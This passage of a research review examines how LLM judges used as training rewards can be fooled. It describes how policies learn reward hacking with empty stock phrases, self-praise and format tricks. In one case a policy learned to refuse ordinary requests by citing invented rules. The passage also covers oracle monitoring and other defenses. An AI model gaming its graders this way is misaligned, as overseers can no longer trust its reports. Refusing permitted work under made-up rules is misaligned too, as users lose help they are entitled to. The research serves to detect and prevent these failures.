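A judge's measured leniency depends on its prompt as well as on the model. Yan and colleagues told their judges to ignore irrelevant details, including units and whether an answer is approximate. A judge that applied this literally would accept "3 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". The prompt of Su and colleagues instead requires a NO whenever the answer is unclear or incomplete.

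### Length, style and authorship

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists features unrelated to quality that can sway a judge, including the order of the answers, their length, their formatting and which model wrote them. Most measurements of these biases come from judges that choose between two responses. Order cannot matter when a judge grades one response at a time, and a reference answer should reduce the influence of style because it gives the judge specific content to look for.

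It is also unclear how well results from paired comparisons carry over to single responses. Yang and colleagues had models judge the same answers both singly and in pairs. Of the models they had not trained themselves, the best gave consistent verdicts only 61% of the time.

A judge can also reach the right verdict because of style. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. One response broke the limit and left out the name. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the other response, as human experts did. But o3 checked the length and the name, while o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. An accuracy benchmark would count both verdicts as correct, although a policy could satisfy o3-mini by adding the heading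 and ignoring the limit.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues split the experts' explanations into separate reasons and calculated what share of them each judge also gave. Among 19 recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even the best matched only about 40%. o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their accuracy was similar. A judge with a low score may still have reasoned well, because each judge could list only a fixed number of reasons and got no credit for valid ones the experts had not mentioned.

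Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies correctness by agreement with the human reasons, so a correct verdict with none of those reasons earns zero. Compared with rewarding the verdict alone, this raised accuracy by 3 points on one benchmark of paired comparisons and by 7 on another. It also raised the share of matching reasons from 25% to 37%.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove bias more directly. They changed the order, length or formatting of answers without changing their meaning, then trained a judge to prefer verdicts that the changes didn't affect. Together with two other training stages, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human choices from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the debiasing stage, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. Counting how often a verdict changes when only the length or formatting does would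 be more informative than overall agreement, which tests for bias indirectly.

A judge may also favor responses written by itself or by a related model. Neither version of VerifyBench reports a separate measurement of this. In Fetanat's experiment on short mathematics answers, a judge identical to the untrained policy worked as well as one ten times its size, but a preference about style can have little effect on such answers. The benchmark of Yan and colleagues could be used to test for this bias, since it includes 91 responses by GPT-4o, which is also one of the judges.

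### Errors that judges share

Developers sometimes combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the paper compared their labels with the majority label among 100 people.

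Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated how strongly these errors correlated between judges. If the average correlation is φ, then *k* judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\varphi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For comparison, ten human labels per pair were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this dataset and two others.

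The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

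Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44.

Part of the correlation may arise because the judges understood the labels differently from people. The judges chose "contradiction" far more often than people did, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people gave the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two responses, the figure was 2.0.

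None of these tasks involved grading an answer against a reference, where models may share fewer errors. If the pattern does hold for that kind of grading, it weakens the common safeguard of checking a training judge against a second, more trusted model, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. When both models accept the same wrong answer, the reward looks more reliable than it is.

### How reliable is the human standard?

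People also disagree about what counts as a match. Agreement among the experts who graded responses for Xuzhao Li and colleagues ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

Some labels are open to dispute even after careful checking. In one question from Yan and colleagues, Zoe picks five apples and six remain on the tree, and the task is to find the difference. The reference answer is 1, but the human label also accepts −1. The benchmark therefore counts it as an error when a judge rejects −1, although many teachers would reject it too. In another question, the reference answer is "no", and the human label accepts the response "No, the context does not provide enough information", even though this response says that the question can't be answered.

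Such cases limit how finely a benchmark can rank good judges. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, the top two models on VerifyBench, differ by one response out of 2,000.

The reference answer may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of individually graded steps in mathematical reasoning. Benchmarks for verifiers do not usually detect such errors, because they test whether the verdict follows the reference. Yan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge not to work out the answer itself.

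As a policy improves, wrong reference answers cause a larger share of the verifier's rejections. Suppose 4% of the references are wrong, and the policy's errors are unrelated to them and never match them. If the policy answers half of the questions correctly, about 4% of the answers the verifier rejects are correct. If the policy answers 96% correctly, that share rises to 49%.

Many questions have no reference answer, and without one, judges agree with people much less. When Yan and colleagues hid the references, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which corresponds to a drop in kappa from 0.92 to 0.58.

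## How do models learn to exploit these rewards, and what prevents it?

A judge error that affects a handful of answers in a test set can affect nearly every answer by the end of a training run. Suppose a policy writes eight rollouts for a hard question and none is correct. The judge rejects seven wrong answers but mistakenly accepts the eighth rollout, a stock opening sentence with no answer in it. Under GRPO, that sentence gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. The update makes the sentence more likely, and because it fits any question, it becomes more likely on other questions too. More rollouts then contain it, the judge mistakenly accepts more of them, and each acceptance reinforces it further.

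Training makes the sentence more common only on questions where the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other rollouts in the group. If the judge accepts the sentence 40% of the time, the sentence becomes more common where 10% of the other rollouts pass and less common where 70% pass. Exploitation is therefore most likely to start on hard questions.

Repairing the judge may not help once the policy produces the empty sentence almost every time. If every rollout in a group is that sentence, an accurate judge gives all of them zero, and the policy has no signal that would lead it back to answering. Whether a run reaches this point depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became dominant within about 170 steps.

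### Training reward and oracle reward

The training reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting the verifier. To tell the two apart, developers can plot it next to an oracle reward, which a more trusted grader assigns without influencing training. If the training reward climbs while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier. For their oracle reward, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

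Their clearest example is a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of grading that agreed with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. They then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets, and the policy exploited it each time.

| Training data | Rewards diverge after about | Score with the rule alone | Score with the fine-tuned verifier |
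|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 450 steps | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 400 steps | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| General science | 200 steps | 41.4% | 35.9% |

The first two rows show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows GPQA-Diamond, on which the untrained policy scored 36.4%. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the largest declines. On DeepScaleR, the oracle reward fell steeply near the end and training collapsed. Most of the responses that the verifier wrongly accepted were either a single character or long meaningless text.

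The model that Huang and colleagues started from was a less accurate grader, but the policy did not exploit it in the same setup. When they tested this model directly, it also accepted meaningless text at high rates. They suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the grader's weaknesses.

### A large judge and empty answers

A much larger judge can fail in the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare its answers with references. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same short phrase introducing some reasoning, with nothing after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses.

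Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on questions from five datasets, using ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows the average false positive rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
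| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| RM-7B (Su and colleagues) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72B model accepted empty answers five times as often as the 7B model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Averages across the ten responses also hide large differences. General-verifier rejected most of them nearly every time but accepted one particular response on 87% of competition problems, and a policy needs only one such response to exploit the reward.

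### Which errors a policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy can exploit only those that it happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a measure that combines both conditions. If the policy produces *N* responses per step, writes a certain pattern in a share *p* of them, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability *a*, the pattern's exposure is

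$$E = N\,p\,a$$

A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it should collect per step at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

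To test this, the researchers needed a policy that produced such patterns often enough, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct almost never did so on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer they studied. They therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, mixing in some of these patterns at three different rates, and then ran GRPO for 300 steps against one of seven judges.

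The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of them. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In six further runs with only two patterns mixed in, the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand, and all six were right.

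All exploitation occurred on hard questions, which the policy initially answered correctly about 17% of the time. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard questions and a policy with patterns mixed in, and in none of the 12 runs on easy questions. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard questions and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a wrongly accepted response had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard questions as on easy ones. The two sets of questions also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the difference.

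These runs also help explain the earlier result with the fine-tuned verifier. Lyu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned verifier and the original model on identical starting policies. The fine-tuned verifier graded ordinary answers more accurately, but it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with all three random seeds and the original with one.

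The experiment tested one small policy and known patterns that the researchers had planted. Without planting, the policy did not exploit the reward within 300 steps. Longer and larger runs give rare patterns more chances to appear. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts per step, so a policy that wrote responses with these patterns at the small policy's natural rate would produce about one per step.

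### How soon planted biases matter

Judges can also be biased toward particular features of otherwise normal answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted such biases. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. Since the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the bonus had visibly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

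They trained Qwen3-4B with four kinds of bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy never exploited the bias in two of the eight combinations, and the table shows the other six. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the score on a benchmark for the same task, followed by the score after training without the bonus.

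| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Score (without bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Certain format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

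The policy took longest to exploit features associated with unsuccessful responses, probably because the unbiased part of the reward discouraged those features at first, while it reinforced features that good responses happened to share. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of how often each feature occurred at the start, and the researchers suggest that the two biases the policy did not exploit were too rare.

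Self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both tasks, and it did the most damage. It pushed the policy's scores below where they were before training, which was 42.8 on health and 31.7 on instructions. A short test run would have missed it because nothing was visibly wrong for more than 450 steps.

### When the stronger evaluator is misled too

An oracle plot reveals exploitation only if the oracle doesn't share the judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the oracle did share them. The task was to follow general instructions, with no reference answers. GPT-OSS-120B was the oracle and rated responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these ratings, either directly or after writing out reasoning, and then used these models as judges for three policies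 with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Most policies trained with judges that gave ratings directly eventually earned close to the maximum reward, while their ratings from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reward and the GPT-OSS-120B rating rose together, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so these runs appeared successful by that rating.

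A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests. The researchers read more than 100 of its responses and found that it consistently cited an invented rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for, then added an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B rated such responses highly. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

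It is therefore unclear how much the reasoning judges resisted exploitation. They had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its ratings. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, the policies exploited them in the ordinary way and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings stayed low. Imitating the reasoning may have passed on GPT-OSS-120B's own weaknesses, so that the same flawed answers earned high ratings from both. Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set did not predict exploitation, since the 14B direct judge scored slightly higher than the 4B reasoning judge (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

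A reference answer should make this strategy harder, because a refusal does not match it. But the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run accepted phrases that matched none of its reference answers.

### Defenses and their costs

Most defenses address one kind of failure, and researchers have tested some of them only on fixed sets of responses, where no policy can adapt to the defense.

| Defense | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested during training? |
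|---|---|---|---|
| Negative training examples | The judge accepts empty answers | 20,000 more examples | No |
| Leaving out the question | The judge solves the problem itself | Lost context | Only offline comparisons |
| Discriminative verifier | Text misleads the judge's written reasoning | Lower recall on hard answers | Yes |
| Rules first | The judge misgrades answers a rule can check | Little compared with judging everything | Yes |
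| Blocking a known pattern | One pattern spreads | Almost none | Yes |
| Periodic oracle checks | Exploitation goes unnoticed | Extra grading | Yes |
| Several judges | One judge has a bias the others lack | One call per judge | Yes |
| Penalty on drift | The policy moves far from its starting point | Slower learning if strong | Yes |

### Making the judge harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 negative examples to the 160,000 examples in RM-7B's original training data. To make them, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it incorrect. The added examples lowered the average rate of false positives on empty responses from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The judge did not become noticeably stricter on real answers, and its agreement with human graders went from 0.91 to 0.90.

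Ordinary training on verdicts seems to have produced most of the resistance to empty answers, since RM-7B already accepted far fewer of them than the general-purpose model it came from (12.6%). Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, however, became more vulnerable with training, possibly because its examples came from a strong model's solutions, while RM-7B learned from the flawed responses of a policy in training. No policy was trained against the improved judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would learn to exploit other weaknesses.

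Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate on empty responses from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On open-ended questions from many fields, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and the judge often needs the question to interpret those answers. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuned verifier saw the question and the original model did not, so the prompt may explain part of the difference between them. It can't explain everything, because general-verifier also saw the question and the policy did not exploit that verifier.

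xVerify, a discriminative verifier that outputs its verdict without reasoning, has the best record in actual training. Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version to train Qwen2.5-7B. The training reward never differed from the oracle reward by more than 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7% at step 550, compared with a best of 17.8% for the exploited verifier. Lyu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter version in six runs with planted patterns, and the policy never exploited it.

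Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative verifier is easier to fool because misleading text can steer the reasoning it writes before its verdict. But judges that write no reasoning can also be fooled. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, all the judges that gave ratings directly failed, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the empty answers when it had to output only YES or NO. xVerify may be harder to fool because it was trained to match a response with a reference answer, a narrower task than rating overall quality.

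Warnings in the judges' prompts did little to prevent manipulation. Liu and colleagues told their judges to give very low ratings to responses written to manipulate the grader. After finding the invented refusals, they rewrote the evaluator's instructions to describe that strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

### Rules and patches

Checking answers with a rule first does not stop a policy from exploiting the model verifier, because empty or meaningless text fails the rule and then goes to the model. In all three of the exploited runs by Huang and colleagues, a rule ran before the fine-tuned verifier. This arrangement does increase recall, which improved the policy when the model had not been fine-tuned as a verifier.

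A rule can also reject a pattern that developers have already noticed. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern spread. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had originally. Patching errors one at a time is therefore slow unless developers first measure which ones the policy is likely to reach. That measurement took 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, but it finds only patterns that someone has thought to include.

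### Watching the run

Oracle checks let developers stop a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, but they do not prevent exploitation. Grading 1,000 responses costs about $2 at the price that Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's grades in 2025. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. An oracle that always grades slightly too high doesn't spoil the comparison, because a constant bias doesn't change how much the gap grows.

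The invented refusals show the limit of this reasoning, because the evaluator's errors grew as the policy learned to trigger them. Reading a sample of high-scoring responses would have exposed the problem. Simple statistics can sometimes reveal such problems too, without a second judge. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, for example, the average response length dropped abruptly.

Some of this reading can be automated. In the experiments with planted biases, the researchers gave a language-model agent the training logs, which contained the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. By comparing early and late responses, the best version of the agent found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. The researchers tested the agent only on runs with a single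 planted bias, but real judges may have several.

### More judges and less drift

Using several judges may help only a little, since Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained policies with groups of judges, reports that using a group reduces the biases of individual judges but not those they share. It also warns that discarding responses on which the judges disagree can remove cases where one judge caught a problem the others missed.

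Shared errors can also make a policy too cautious. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when all the judges on a panel tend to doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the trained policy may refuse to give such answers.

Sampling several verdicts from one judge is no more reliable. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false positive rate on empty responses fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

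The last defense is a penalty on drift from the starting model, like the one that Roit and colleagues used for summaries. With a coefficient β and the usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average reward of a policy π that started as π₀ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A short, common phrase incurs only a small penalty. Suppose the starting model writes an empty sentence once in 10,000 responses and the policy learns to write it every time. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so with β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.09. If the judge accepts the sentence 90% of the time and had accepted 20% of the policy's earlier answers, the average reward rises by 0.70, far more than the penalty. Zhao and colleagues used this β in their run that collapsed. A much larger β could make the penalty outweigh the gain,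 but it would also restrain useful changes.

Liu and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B direct judge and a Llama-3.1-8B policy. The policy exploited the judge in a similar way at every setting.
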